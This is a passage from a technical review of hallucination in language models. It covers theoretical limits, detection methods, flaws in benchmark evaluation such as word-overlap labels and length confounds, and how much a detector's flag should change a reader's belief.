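Villani and colleagues' theorem about their Calibrated Entropy Score on long answers depends on the same conditions. It requires tokens to be independent and the entropies in false answers to have a higher mean and a higher maximum than those in true answers.

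### Facts that appear once in training

Other theorems concern how often a model must produce falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider arbitrary facts, which a model cannot work out from other facts by any rule. Their example is that someone had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. They assume ideal conditions: the world never changes, the training documents are independent draws from one source, and every fact in them is true.

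A training set might contain ten sentences about birthdays, of which four give Ada's, three give Ben's, and the other three give Cleo's, Dev's and Eva's once each. Three of the ten sentences contain a fact that appears only once, so the Good–Turing estimate is a 3/10 chance that the next sentence from the same source will contain a new fact.

In this setting, a calibrated model assigns statements roughly the same total probability as they have in the source, so it puts about 30% of its probability on birthdays that were not in its training data. The model cannot determine which of these are true from that data, and each person has 364 wrong birthdays for every right one, so nearly all of the 30% goes to false statements.

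The theorem turns this into a lower limit that holds with 99% probability:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements / false statements) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. With ten documents, the last term is 2.2, so the theorem guarantees nothing. With a million, it is only 0.007. The third term is a bigger problem for birthdays, because 300/364 is 0.82. The theorem then guarantees errors only if more than 82% of the training sentences contain a fact that appears only once. The guarantee is stronger for statements that can be wrong in millions of ways, such as who ate what, where and when.

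*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version of their earlier paper, largely removes this weakness. Its theorem also covers prompts and the answer "I don't know". For N training examples, it replaces the last two terms with 2/364 (the value for birthdays) and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N. If 20% of the examples are birthdays that appear once, a perfectly calibrated model must have an error rate of at least 19% with a billion examples, but at least 8% with a million. This limit is nearly the best possible, because the same theorem describes a calibrated model with an error rate barely above 20%.

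None of this applies to facts that appear repeatedly in training data, such as national capitals. It also doesn't explain invented book and article references, because real references usually appear in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store references less reliably than databases do.

These theorems do not limit detection either. A calibrated model spreads its probability widely over facts it has never seen, and uncertainty measures work best when probability is spread this way. Kalai and Vempala consider their result consistent with studies that identify hallucinations using only the model itself.

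### Writing answers and judging them

Kalai and colleagues derive their limit from a more general result that connects writing answers with judging them. They imagine a test in which half of the examples are valid answers and half are errors chosen at random from all plausible errors. A simple classifier accepts an answer if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. If V is the number of valid answers, then

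model's error rate ≥ 2 × classifier's error rate − V/E − δ

δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted answers and the total they have in the training source.

The proof considers the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. If the classifier accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/E, which is more than twice the error's 1/(2E) share of the test. This is the source of the factor of 2. If the classifier rejects a valid answer, the model gives that answer too little probability. A calibrated model must then give the missing probability to other answers that the classifier rejects, most of which are errors.

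For a single unknown birthday, V is 1 and E is 364. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the classifier rejects every date. Its only mistake is rejecting the valid date, but that date makes up half of the test, so the classifier's error rate is 0.5. The theorem then gives a minimum error rate for the model of 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate, 364/365, is also about 99.7%.

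This classifier is itself a detector based on the model's probabilities, and the theorem also limits its error rate. If a calibrated model makes errors only 4% of the time and V/E is tiny, the classifier is wrong on at most about 2% of the test. But the test uses random errors, so this limit doesn't cover the errors that a real detector has to classify. Those are the errors that the model actually makes, and it may give them a high probability.

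### Abstention and objections

A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors. Kalai and colleagues also describe a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator and declines all others. Neither is calibrated in the sense the theorems require, so neither contradicts them. Kalai and Vempala write that their result does not make hallucination inevitable, since later training can reduce it, though the model becomes less calibrated.

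Abstention usually costs some correct answers. Kalai and colleagues tested this on 4,326 factual questions with four models that were current in late 2025. Each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and abstained if they were not. The shares of wrong answers below follow from the published accuracy and a score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones:

| Model | Correct, before | Correct, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after |
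| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

For Gemini 3 Pro, the check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers and a seventh of the right ones. A developer judged only on accuracy would not adopt it, because it reduces the number of right answers. The researchers' main complaint about current benchmarks is that they create this incentive.

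*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves that a suitable algorithm with enough good data can make hallucinations as rare as desired, though it can't eliminate them over infinitely many inputs. The paper responds to proofs of inevitability based on what computers can calculate in principle, not to the argument from facts seen once. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many collections the share of items that appear exactly once stays about the same as the collection grows. If facts behave this way, a larger corpus alone will not remove guesses about facts seen once.

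### Learning only from correct examples

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) studies detection directly. It starts from a list of possible worlds, each defined by the set of statements true in it. One of these is the real world, but the detector isn't told which. The detector receives true statements one at a time, in any order, and every true statement eventually appears. It can also check whether a statement is true in any given possible world and whether the model can produce it.

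After each example, the detector guesses whether the model ever produces a false statement. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its guesses are right. The researchers prove that a detector can do this for every possible model if and only if some algorithm can identify the real world from the same examples. In work on language learning from the 1960s to 1980, E. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had already shown that such identification is impossible for most kinds of collection.

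In a small example of the problem, all the statements are numbered. In world 1 only statement 1 is true, in world 2 only statements 1 and 2 are true, and so on. In one further world, every statement is true. The model can produce every statement, so it hallucinates in every world except the one where they are all true.

An opponent who chooses the order of the examples shows statement 1 repeatedly. The detector must eventually guess that the model hallucinates, or it would fail in world 1. The opponent then shows statement 2 until the detector makes the same guess again, then statement 3, and so on. Continuing forever, the opponent shows every statement, so the model never hallucinates, yet the detector guesses wrongly infinitely often.

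Karbasi and colleagues use a different example, in which the true statements are the multiples of an unknown number. They write that no detector exists for it, but this appears to be a mistake. The smallest multiple is the unknown number itself, so a detector that always guesses the smallest number shown so far will eventually be right. The mistake doesn't affect their theorem.

The result changes if the detector eventually receives every statement with a correct label of true or false. It can then succeed for any countable list of worlds by checking whether the model can produce any statement labelled false. In the numbered example, the detector can decide as soon as it learns that statement 57 is false.

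The labels bring in information about the world that the model's output does not contain. But the researchers leave open how many labels a detector needs and how wrong labels would affect it. Their detector has no access to word probabilities or hidden states, so the negative result doesn't rule out the signatures that practical detectors use. The result also concerns whether a model ever hallucinates, while users want to know whether a particular answer is hallucinated.

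Later work has relaxed other parts of this framework. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) considers whether a less demanding form of identification avoids the old negative results. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) allow a program that generates statements to make errors forever, as long as their share stays below a limit. They prove that for any limit above zero, some collections can be handled at that error rate but no lower. For other collections, an opponent can prevent the program from ever producing a correct new statement. These results concern generation, but Karbasi and colleagues had suggested a similar relaxation for detection, in which the detector only has to decide whether the share of hallucinations exceeds a threshold.

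### Guarantees from labelled answers

Conformal methods guarantee a false-alarm rate without assuming any particular distribution of scores. Suppose a tester has suspicion scores for 99 answers known to be true. If a new answer is also true and comes from the same population, its score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. A tester who flags new answers that rank in the top five will therefore flag a true one 5% of the time.

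This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed errors. Random scores would also meet it, while catching only 5% of the false answers. A tester can use known false answers instead, which limits missed errors but not false alarms. Another option is to choose a threshold for abstaining that keeps the share of wrong answers low. *Mitigating LLM hallucinations via conformal abstention* (2024), which Kalai and colleagues cite, takes this approach. A model can always meet such a target by declining every question.

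The 5% false alarm rate is also an average over the whole population. If 90% of the true answers are about well-known subjects and have a rate of 2%, the other 10% can have a rate of 32%. The 5% is an average over possible sets of 99 answers too, and an unlucky set can easily produce a rate of 8%.

Multiple-testing methods are useful when a tester combines several scores. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025) treat detection as a hypothesis test and propose one such method in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*. Without a correction, ten independent scores, each with a 5% false alarm rate, will together flag about 40% of true answers. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by ten to give each score a limit of 0.5%. This keeps the total false alarm rate at or below 5% even if the scores are related. But the tester would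 need at least 199 known answers to apply it, because with only 99, the highest possible rank corresponds to 1% and the corrected test could never flag anything.

A tester who checks many answers may care more about what share of the flags are wrong. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of true answers among those flagged. The tester first converts each score into a p-value, the chance that a true answer would score at least as high. For 100 answers and a limit of 10%, the tester then finds the largest k such that the k-th smallest p-value is at most k/1,000, and flags the k answers with the smallest p-values. The guarantee requires valid p-values that are independent or positively related in certain ways.

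All these guarantees depend on the labels. If a judge labeled answers by checking them against a document, the guarantees apply to whether the document supports an answer, not whether the answer is true. Labeling mistakes also matter, especially if they are more common among unusual answers. If a judge wrongly rejects true answers with high scores, those answers are left out of the reference set, so the threshold is too low and the test flags more than 5% of true answers.

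They also depend on future answers coming from the same population as the labelled ones. A new model, a new kind of user or a different mix of subjects can break this assumption, and a tester can sometimes tell from a change in the scores. But if the town elects a new mayor, the scores stay the same, and the tester needs a fresh label to find out that "Ana Ruiz" is now wrong.

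## Do the published accuracy figures hold up?

Researchers measure a detector's AUROC by choosing questions, collecting a model's answers or taking answers from a benchmark, labeling each answer good or bad, and comparing the labels with the detector's scores. Each step can raise the AUROC without making the detector better at finding false answers.

### Labels based on word overlap

Checking thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so many studies have a program compare each answer with a reference answer. A common measure is ROUGE-L, which other researchers developed for summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. Dividing the length of that sequence by the length of the answer gives the precision, P, and dividing it by the length of the reference gives the recall, R. The score combines the two:

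F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris", recall is 1, precision is 1/6 and the score is 0.29. With a threshold of 0.3, this correct answer counts as a hallucination. If the reference is instead "The capital of France is Paris", the wrong answer "The capital of France is Lyon" scores 0.83 and counts as correct.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured how much this matters. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answer questions from NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA. They labelled every answer twice, once with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and once by asking GPT-4o mini whether it was correct. The average AUROCs were:

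| Detector | Llama, word overlap | Llama, judge | Mistral, word overlap | Mistral, judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore (spread of hidden states over ten answers) | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Effective rank (number of directions the hidden states use) | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |

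Which detector scores best depends on how the answers are labeled. With word overlap, effective rank comes first for Llama and EigenScore for Mistral, but with the judge, semantic entropy is best for both. The largest drop from switching to the judge was for perplexity with Mistral on NQ-Open, where AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides by the lower figure, but as a share of the original AUROC it is 31%. Three of the five detectors scored higher on Llama's answers with the judge, though not all by much, so word overlap doesn't always inflate a detector's score.

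Three people also checked 200 of Mistral's answers, a sample chosen to include many cases where the two labelling methods disagreed. They confirmed about 74% of the errors reported by the judge, but only 40% of those reported by ROUGE-L. Both figures would probably be higher in an ordinary sample. In the judge's labels, the researchers also counted refusals as hallucinations, so a detector that merely recognises "I don't know" gets credit for catching errors.

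### When the labels and the detector share a bias

Labelling mistakes can also make a detector look worse. Suppose a share *a* of the answers labelled false are actually true, and a share *b* of those labelled true are actually false. If these mistakes have nothing to do with the detector's scores, then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (real AUROC − 0.5) × (1 − a − b)

If a detector's true AUROC is 0.80 and 10% of the examples in each group are mislabeled, its measured AUROC is 0.74. These errors move every detector's AUROC towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so the detectors' ranking stays the same on average.

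*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves that the ranking of detectors is no longer reliable if the labelling mistakes correlate with a detector's scores. Its main example is answer length. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks as the answer grows. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a one-token "Paris" has a probability of 0.9, while a six-token sentence containing the same fact has 0.53. A detector based on this probability rates the sentence as more suspicious, and ROUGE-L marks it as wrong, so the AUROC counts a false alarm as a correct detection.

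Santilli and colleagues tested eight detectors on four models and four question sets, and labelled the answers in seven ways. Baselines that used only answer length were competitive under most word-overlap labels but ranked last when language models judged the answers. Human labels for 450 answers agreed most closely with the language-model judges.

In *The Illusion of Progress*, however, length remained useful when a judge graded the answers. With five worked examples in the prompt, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, second only to semantic entropy (0.732) among the detectors compared. For Llama, length reached 0.721, well below perplexity's 0.784. The two studies used different models and prompts, and counting refusals as errors may have raised length's AUROC in the second one, since a refusal is usually longer than a name. *The Illusion of Progress*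 also reports correlations of 0.83 and 0.89 between EigenScore and length on the two models, so length accounts for roughly 70% to 80% of the variation in a score that is meant to measure agreement between hidden states.

The most extreme case is the question-answering part of HaluEval. Its correct answers are typically names or numbers of about three tokens, while its hallucinated answers are sentences of about 15 tokens. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin found that length alone distinguishes the two with an AUROC of 0.965. If the lengths followed bell curves of equal width, a simple length limit would classify about 90% of the answers correctly. The 92% and 95% accuracies that Dasgupta and colleagues reported on this set are therefore much less impressive.

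Length can also push a score's AUROC below chance. One version of Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin's word-frequency score had an AUROC of 0.158 on the same answers. Reversing the score would raise that to 0.842 and make it look like a strong detector, but the researchers attribute the result mainly to length and vocabulary.

### Errors written to order

Another problem with HaluEval is that ChatGPT wrote its false answers on request. Marín argues that such text carries traces of the instruction to write something false, so a detector may learn to recognise the style of an invented answer. The false answers in his own test set are a person's guesses, and he matched the lengths of the true and false answers, which averaged 56 and 57 words.

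Errors written for a benchmark also differ in content from the errors a model makes itself. A model usually makes a mistake because it gives the wrong answer a fairly high probability, but a benchmark can contain mistakes that the tested model would never make. If a model has learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia, a supplied answer of "Sydney" will have a low probability and be easy to detect. The error is harder to detect when the model produces "Sydney" itself.

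*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compares 22 detectors on six test sets, using 12 open-weight models with up to 72 billion parameters. It reports that in four of the sets, including HaluEval, the prompt contains both a correct and a false answer. A baseline that compares only the wording of the answers scored 0.98 on HaluEval. This baseline is hard to interpret because its published formula compares the false answer with the reference and doesn't specify how to score a correct answer.

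A second run of DRIFT, the paper's own trained probe, provides better evidence. DRIFT measures how hidden states change between layers. It scored 0.96 on HaluEval's ready-made answers but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers.

The researchers also conclude that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, a set of human-labeled natural answers based on retrieved documents, but their own results include scores of 0.39 and 0.78. The 0.78 came from a probe that measures how much the hidden states vary over ten samples, so the conclusion that nothing works on RAGTruth is too strong.

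DRIFT scored about 0.91 on HaluBench, and so did SAPLMA, an older probe that reads a single layer. Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat HaluBench as a set of natural answers, but Marín lists it among the benchmarks for which a language model was told to write the false answers. The wording baseline scored 0.77 on HaluBench, far above the 0.50 that the paper gives elsewhere for natural answers, so some of the 0.91 may also come from the wording.

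There is similar reason for caution about the near-chance results for older detectors. The study describes HalluShift as a single cosine distance between two layers, but the original method trains a network on many such shifts and on word probabilities.

### Hard questions and easy topics

A detector can score well just by identifying which questions are hard. Suppose a model gets 90% of sports questions right but only 10% of history questions, with equal numbers of each. A detector that flags every history answer has an AUROC of 0.90, although it can't distinguish a true history answer from a false one.

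Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured this effect using a sentence encoder with only 22.7 million parameters. The encoder received only the questions, not Llama 3 8B's answers or internal states. A classifier trained on its output still predicted which questions Llama would get wrong, with an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.83 on six question sets.

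Topic was one clue, and the form of the question was another, since even a guess at a yes-or-no question is right about half the time. Incomplete answer keys also contributed. If the key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, a grading program marks "mathematics" as wrong, and a classifier can learn that questions about people's fields tend to produce "errors".

Researchers can expose these shortcuts by removing yes-or-no questions and by keeping the topics in the test data separate from those in the training data. On ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions, separating the topics reduced the question-only classifier's AUROC from 0.83 to 0.58 and that of a probe on Llama's hidden states from 0.89 to 0.70. The probe's advantage over the question-only classifier grew from 0.06 to 0.13, so the probe's scores contain some information about the model. Llama 3 70B showed a similar fall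 in AUROC, from 0.90 to 0.69.

The results were worse on Explain, a set that requires longer answers. The 8B probe's score fell from 0.85 to 0.69 when the topics changed, and its advantage over the question-only classifier shrank from 0.15 to 0.07.

Some of these drops may have other causes, since a probe can also learn useful patterns that apply only to certain topics. Question difficulty is also a reasonable clue if future questions resemble the test questions. But someone who asks about medieval history already knows the question's topic and wants to know whether this particular answer is wrong.

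A score based on word probabilities depended less on topic. When Seo and colleagues told the 8B model to answer in one word and used the probabilities of its first token, the AUROC on ParaRel was 0.69 before they separated the topics and 0.73 afterwards. The second figure is slightly better than the probe's on new topics, although the probe used thousands of numbers.

### Moving a threshold or a detector

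Anyone who uses a detector has to set a threshold. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) set thresholds for 19 detectors using 500 labelled answers and tested them on 1,000 others. For each target, such as catching 80% of the false answers, they recorded the gap between the target and the share the detector caught, then averaged the gaps over all targets from 0 to 100%.

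For Llama 3 8B's answers to TriviaQA, the average gaps depended on where the threshold came from:

| Detector | Threshold from TriviaQA | From search queries | From school mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| Average log-probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.173 |
| SAPLMA | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.142 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
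| EigenScore | 0.040 | 0.096 | 0.295 |

With a gap of 0.295, a tester who wants to catch 80% of the false answers might catch only about 50%. The measure doesn't show the direction of the gap, so the detector could instead catch far more than intended and raise many extra false alarms.

Small differences in accuracy probably mean little. For GPT-4o mini, 10 of 16 detectors did better on TriviaQA with a threshold set on search queries than with one set on TriviaQA itself.

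Most detectors lost little accuracy when the prompt contained typing errors or followed earlier messages in the chat, but many became less accurate when it included an instruction to answer confidently. A company could easily put such an instruction in its chatbot's system prompt. Detection was also less accurate on individual claims in long answers than on short trivia answers. Bakman and colleagues got the best results on long answers by writing several questions about each claim and having the model answer them.

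Trained detectors transfer unevenly between subjects, as earlier tests of internal probes found. In the transfer test in *PARALLAX*, DRIFT had an AUROC of 0.80 on HaluBench but between 0.48 and 0.60 on the other five test sets. The researchers trained a new probe for each of their 12 models, so their good results across models don't show that a single probe works on several models.

Bakman and colleagues also did not test thresholds set on one model on another. Such thresholds may transfer poorly, since in *The Illusion of Progress* perplexity correlated with answer length at 0.84 for Llama and −0.42 for Mistral. The same perplexity threshold would tend to flag long answers from Llama and short answers from Mistral.

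### Models that reason first

Chain-of-thought prompting tells a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, tested how this affects detection. They first used multiple-choice questions and the probabilities of the answer options. The second model in this table is a version of Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model:

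| Model and question set | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, with reasoning | AUROC, direct | AUROC, with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Challenge (science) | 90.5% | 97.7% | 0.860 | 0.774 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU (academic subjects) | 80.8% | 91.6% | 0.800 | 0.761 |
| R1-trained Llama 8B, ARC-Challenge | 67.4% | 87.9% | 0.782 | 0.702 |
| R1-trained Llama 8B, MMLU | 54.6% | 77.4% | 0.718 | 0.642 |

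Reasoning also made the models much more certain, including when they were wrong. On ARC-Challenge, the R1-trained model's entropy over the answer options fell by more than 90%.

Llama made only about 27 errors on ARC-Challenge with reasoning, so the 95% interval around its AUROC of 0.774 is wide, roughly 0.67 to 0.88 by a standard approximation. The drop on MMLU is based on more than 1,000 errors and is much more reliable. Part of that drop may occur because reasoning corrects the mistakes that a detector would have caught most easily. The AUROC would then fall even if the detector worked just as well on the remaining errors.

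Reasoning can still be worthwhile when it lowers a detector's AUROC, because it can also reduce the number of errors. On ARC-Challenge, a detector would have to catch about three quarters of the errors Llama makes without reasoning to leave as few undetected as Llama makes in total with reasoning.

In their main experiment, Cheng and colleagues compared eight detectors with and without reasoning on open-ended questions and summaries. With reasoning, the AUROC fell in only 440 of 768 settings (57%), and many of the settings share the same models and questions, so the harm is less general than the paper's title suggests.

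Accuracy fell most for detectors that ask a model how certain it is. One model named the wrong film as Walter Matthau's first, but its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0 after it wrote that it was relying on sources such as IMDb. Methods that compare repeated answers lost less accuracy. For the same question, one of these methods sampled 15 answers, and three named the right film.

Later work on reasoning models points to similar problems. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, concludes that a detector has to follow the reasoning and not just the final answer. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) says that most existing probes treat each step separately and miss how errors build up. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tests a method that uses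 token probabilities to predict whether a model's answers will agree. The method did well on familiar data, but on different mathematics questions it did worse than the raw probabilities.

Reasoning can help when the detector is a language model. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on located and corrected false passages more accurately on one of two test sets. On the other, they caught more hallucinations and gave fewer "uncertain" verdicts.

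Most of this evidence comes from small or old models. Both models in *The Illusion of Progress* and most of those Cheng and colleagues tested had 7 to 8 billion parameters. Bakman and colleagues used Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini. *PARALLAX* included much larger models, such as a 70-billion-parameter R1-trained Llama on which DRIFT reached 0.87 on HaluBench, but no commercial ones. The detector results in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (July 2026) are for Llama 3.1 8B. Pawar and colleagues' tests on GPT-5.4 are among the few on a recent commercial model, and they used at most 200 questions per task. How well these detectors work on the leading models of late 2026 is largely unknown.

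### What a credible evaluation needs

Researchers should test a detector on held-out data, meaning answers that played no part in designing it, training it or setting its threshold. Villani and colleagues instead built and scored their entropy test on the same answers. Trying many versions of a detector can produce a good result by chance. With 100 true and 100 false answers, the best of 20 independent but useless detectors would have an expected AUROC of about 0.58. For a trained detector, the held-out questions should also include topics absent from the training data.

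A detector should be compared with a baseline that uses only the length of the same answers. A trained detector should also be compared with one that uses only the question. If length alone reaches 0.70 and the detector 0.72, the detector adds very little. Detectors being compared with each other also need access to the same information, which is why *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* warns against comparing a method that can read outside evidence directly with detectors that can't.

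People should check a random sample of the labels, and a separate sample of cases where the labelling methods disagree. A language model that judges the answers should not also be part of the detector, because the judge and the detector could make the same mistakes, as Santilli and colleagues warn. The labels should record separately whether an answer is supported and whether it is true, and refusals should have their own label.

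An average hides differences in accuracy between types of error, so an evaluation should report results for each type. At a minimum, it should separate errors that vary when the model answers the same question again from errors it repeats, and errors the model made on its own from errors written deliberately for the test. Each group needs enough examples to give a useful estimate.

An evaluation should state what share of false answers the detector catches, and what share of true ones it flags, at a threshold chosen in advance. Even with an AUROC of 0.80, a threshold that flags 5% of true answers catches only about a third of the false ones, if the scores for true and false answers follow bell curves of equal width. Small test sets also make these rates imprecise. If a detector flags five of 100 true answers, the 95% interval for its false-alarm rate runs from about 2% to 11%.

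## How much should a detector's verdict change what a reader believes?

Suppose a detector flags 50% of false claims and 20% of true ones. If the scores of true and false claims follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is about 0.72, which is better than the median of about 0.65 that Villani and colleagues found for both entropy and sampling methods. How much a reader learns from a flag also depends on how common false claims are.

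### Odds and likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratio of a verdict is the chance of getting it for a false claim divided by the chance of getting it for a true one. For a flag from this detector, it is 0.50 / 0.20, or 2.5. For a pass, it is 0.50 / 0.80, or 0.625. Bayes' rule combines the ratio with what the reader believed beforehand:

odds of falsehood after the verdict = odds before it × likelihood ratio

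The odds that a claim is false are the probability that it is false divided by the probability that it is true. A reader who knows nothing else about a claim can start from the base rate, the share of all claims that are false. A base rate of 5% gives odds of 5/95, or 0.053. A flag from the detector raises the odds to 0.132, a probability of about 12%, and a pass lowers them to 0.033, a probability of about 3%.

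Counting claims gives the same result. Of 1,000 claims, 50 are false and the detector flags 25 of them. It also flags 190 of the 950 true ones. Only 25 of the 215 flagged claims are false, and the other 25 false claims are among the 785 it does not flag.

| Base rate | False if flagged | False if passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 12% | 3% |
| 27% | 48% | 19% |

Both base rates are realistic. Gemini 4 Carbon got about 5% of the AA-Omniscience questions wrong, and the median error rate in the tests by Villani and colleagues was 27%. With the same detector, a claim that passes at the higher base rate is more likely to be false than one that is flagged at the lower rate.

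In a report with 19 true claims and one false one, the detector will flag about four of the true claims on average and has an even chance of missing the false one. If it judges each claim independently, it has a 99% chance of flagging at least one claim in a report of 20 true claims.

If 5% of claims are false, a flagged claim is more likely false than true only when the likelihood ratio exceeds 19. Raising the threshold until this detector flagged only 1% of true claims would bring the ratio to about 7. A flagged claim would then be false about 27% of the time, but the detector would catch only 7% of the false claims.

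The score is more informative than the flag, which doesn't distinguish claims that barely cross the threshold from those that score far above it. At the original threshold, a claim that only just qualifies for a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, which raises the probability that it is false from 5% to 7%. A score that only 1% of true claims exceed has a ratio of about 5, which raises the same probability from 5% to 21%.

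### Combining several detectors

If two detectors make their mistakes independently, their likelihood ratios multiply. Two flags with a ratio of 2.5 each give a combined ratio of 6.25, which raises a 5% probability of fabrication to about 25%. But most signatures of fabrication are different ways to measure the same uncertainty. When a model guesses a birthday, its token entropy is high and its answers vary for the same reason. An obscure name can increase both the entropy and the variation even when the answer is right.

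Suppose that, among the claims the first detector flags, the second flags 80% of the false ones and 60% of the true ones. The second flag then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.33. The combined ratio is 3.3, and the probability that the claim is false rises to 15% instead of 25%.

Adding more detectors of this kind helps only up to a limit if their scores are correlated. Averaging four equally good, independent scores would raise the AUROC from 0.72 to 0.88. If every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.7 among true claims and also among false claims, the average would reach only 0.75, and adding more such scores could not raise it above about 0.76.

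Pawar and colleagues tested combinations on real answers. Besides their trained classifier, Stacked, they tested CoCoA, an existing method that multiplies a model's uncertainty about an answer by how much the answer differs in meaning from other samples. The AUROCs for GPT-5.4, taking the best version of each method, were:

| Task | Differences in meaning | Word probabilities (TopK) | CoCoA | Stacked |
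| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.634 | 0.630 | 0.670 | 0.629 |
| Two-fact questions | 0.668 | 0.709 | 0.702 | 0.720 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.549 | 0.745 | 0.621 | 0.678 |
| Financial summaries | 0.750 | 0.560 | 0.694 | 0.630 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.774 | 0.812 | 0.770 | 0.808 |

A combination beat both single signals on only two of the five tasks, by 0.036 and 0.011. These leads are too small to mean much, because on every task the leading method's confidence interval overlapped at least one other method's.

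Combining the signals reduces the risk of relying on the wrong one. A tester who used only word probabilities would have done well on cheques and badly on summaries. The best version of Stacked was within 0.05 of the leading method in 20 of the 26 combinations of model and task. But some of what it learned may be specific to the task. On reading comprehension, answer length was among the most informative features, probably because the right answers are short extracts from a passage.

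More detail about one signal can help as much as adding a second. On the finance and law questions, TopK's AUROC rose from 0.621 to 0.721 when it used the three most likely tokens at each step instead of one. For GPT-5.4, the provider returned only one token per step, so the entropy part of TopK was always zero and the score measured only how much the model's confidence varied from sample to sample.

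### Checking a claim against a source

A source can provide evidence that does not depend on the uncertainty of the model that wrote the text. In retrieval-based verification, a program splits the text into claims and searches for documents about each one. A language model then judges whether the documents support the claim, contradict it or don't address it. That judgment is much closer to what a reader wants to know than whether the model that wrote the claim was uncertain.

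The web-search labelling that Obeso and colleagues used for their probes caught 81% of deliberately inserted errors, with a false-alarm rate of 16%. This gives likelihood ratios of about 5.1 for a flag and 0.23 for a pass. If 5% of claims were false, a flagged claim would have about a 21% chance of being false, and a passed claim about 1.2%. Most flags would therefore be false alarms, even with web search. A model's own errors may also be harder to catch than inserted ones.

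An evidence-based detector's accuracy depends heavily on finding the right document. The one Tong and colleagues tested was almost perfect on questions about scientists whose profiles it had, but close to guessing on school mathematics, probably because few documents contain the answer to a newly written arithmetic problem.

Checking sources also takes time. Sam Illingworth, a researcher who asks chatbots for the original source of every fact, estimates in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (2026) that each check takes about two minutes. At that rate, checking every claim in the 20-claim report would take 40 minutes. Checking only the four or so that the detector flags would take about nine minutes, but would miss the false claim half the time.

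A program is faster, but it still needs at least one search and one comparison per claim. At the Dutch company AFAS, an employee had to check each chatbot answer before it went to a customer. The University of Groningen's *New framework verifies AI-generated chatbot answers* (2026) describes a system that researchers developed with AFAS to speed this up. The system is modelled on how human experts judge whether an answer is correct.

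A check against a source can approve a false claim if the source is wrong. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, describes a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, which rates news sites. They wrote queries based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked the stories and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. A checking program that treats the top search results as evidence could also accept false stories.

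Sometimes a search finds no source. If searches fail for 90% of invented claims and for 30% of true claims about obscure people, a failed search has a likelihood ratio of 3, which makes it only slightly stronger evidence of falsehood than a flag from the detector above. Searches also fail most often for little-known subjects, which statistical detectors tend to flag wrongly.

### Fabricated citations

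A catalogue or web search can usually show whether a cited work exists, but checking whether it supports the claim requires reading it.

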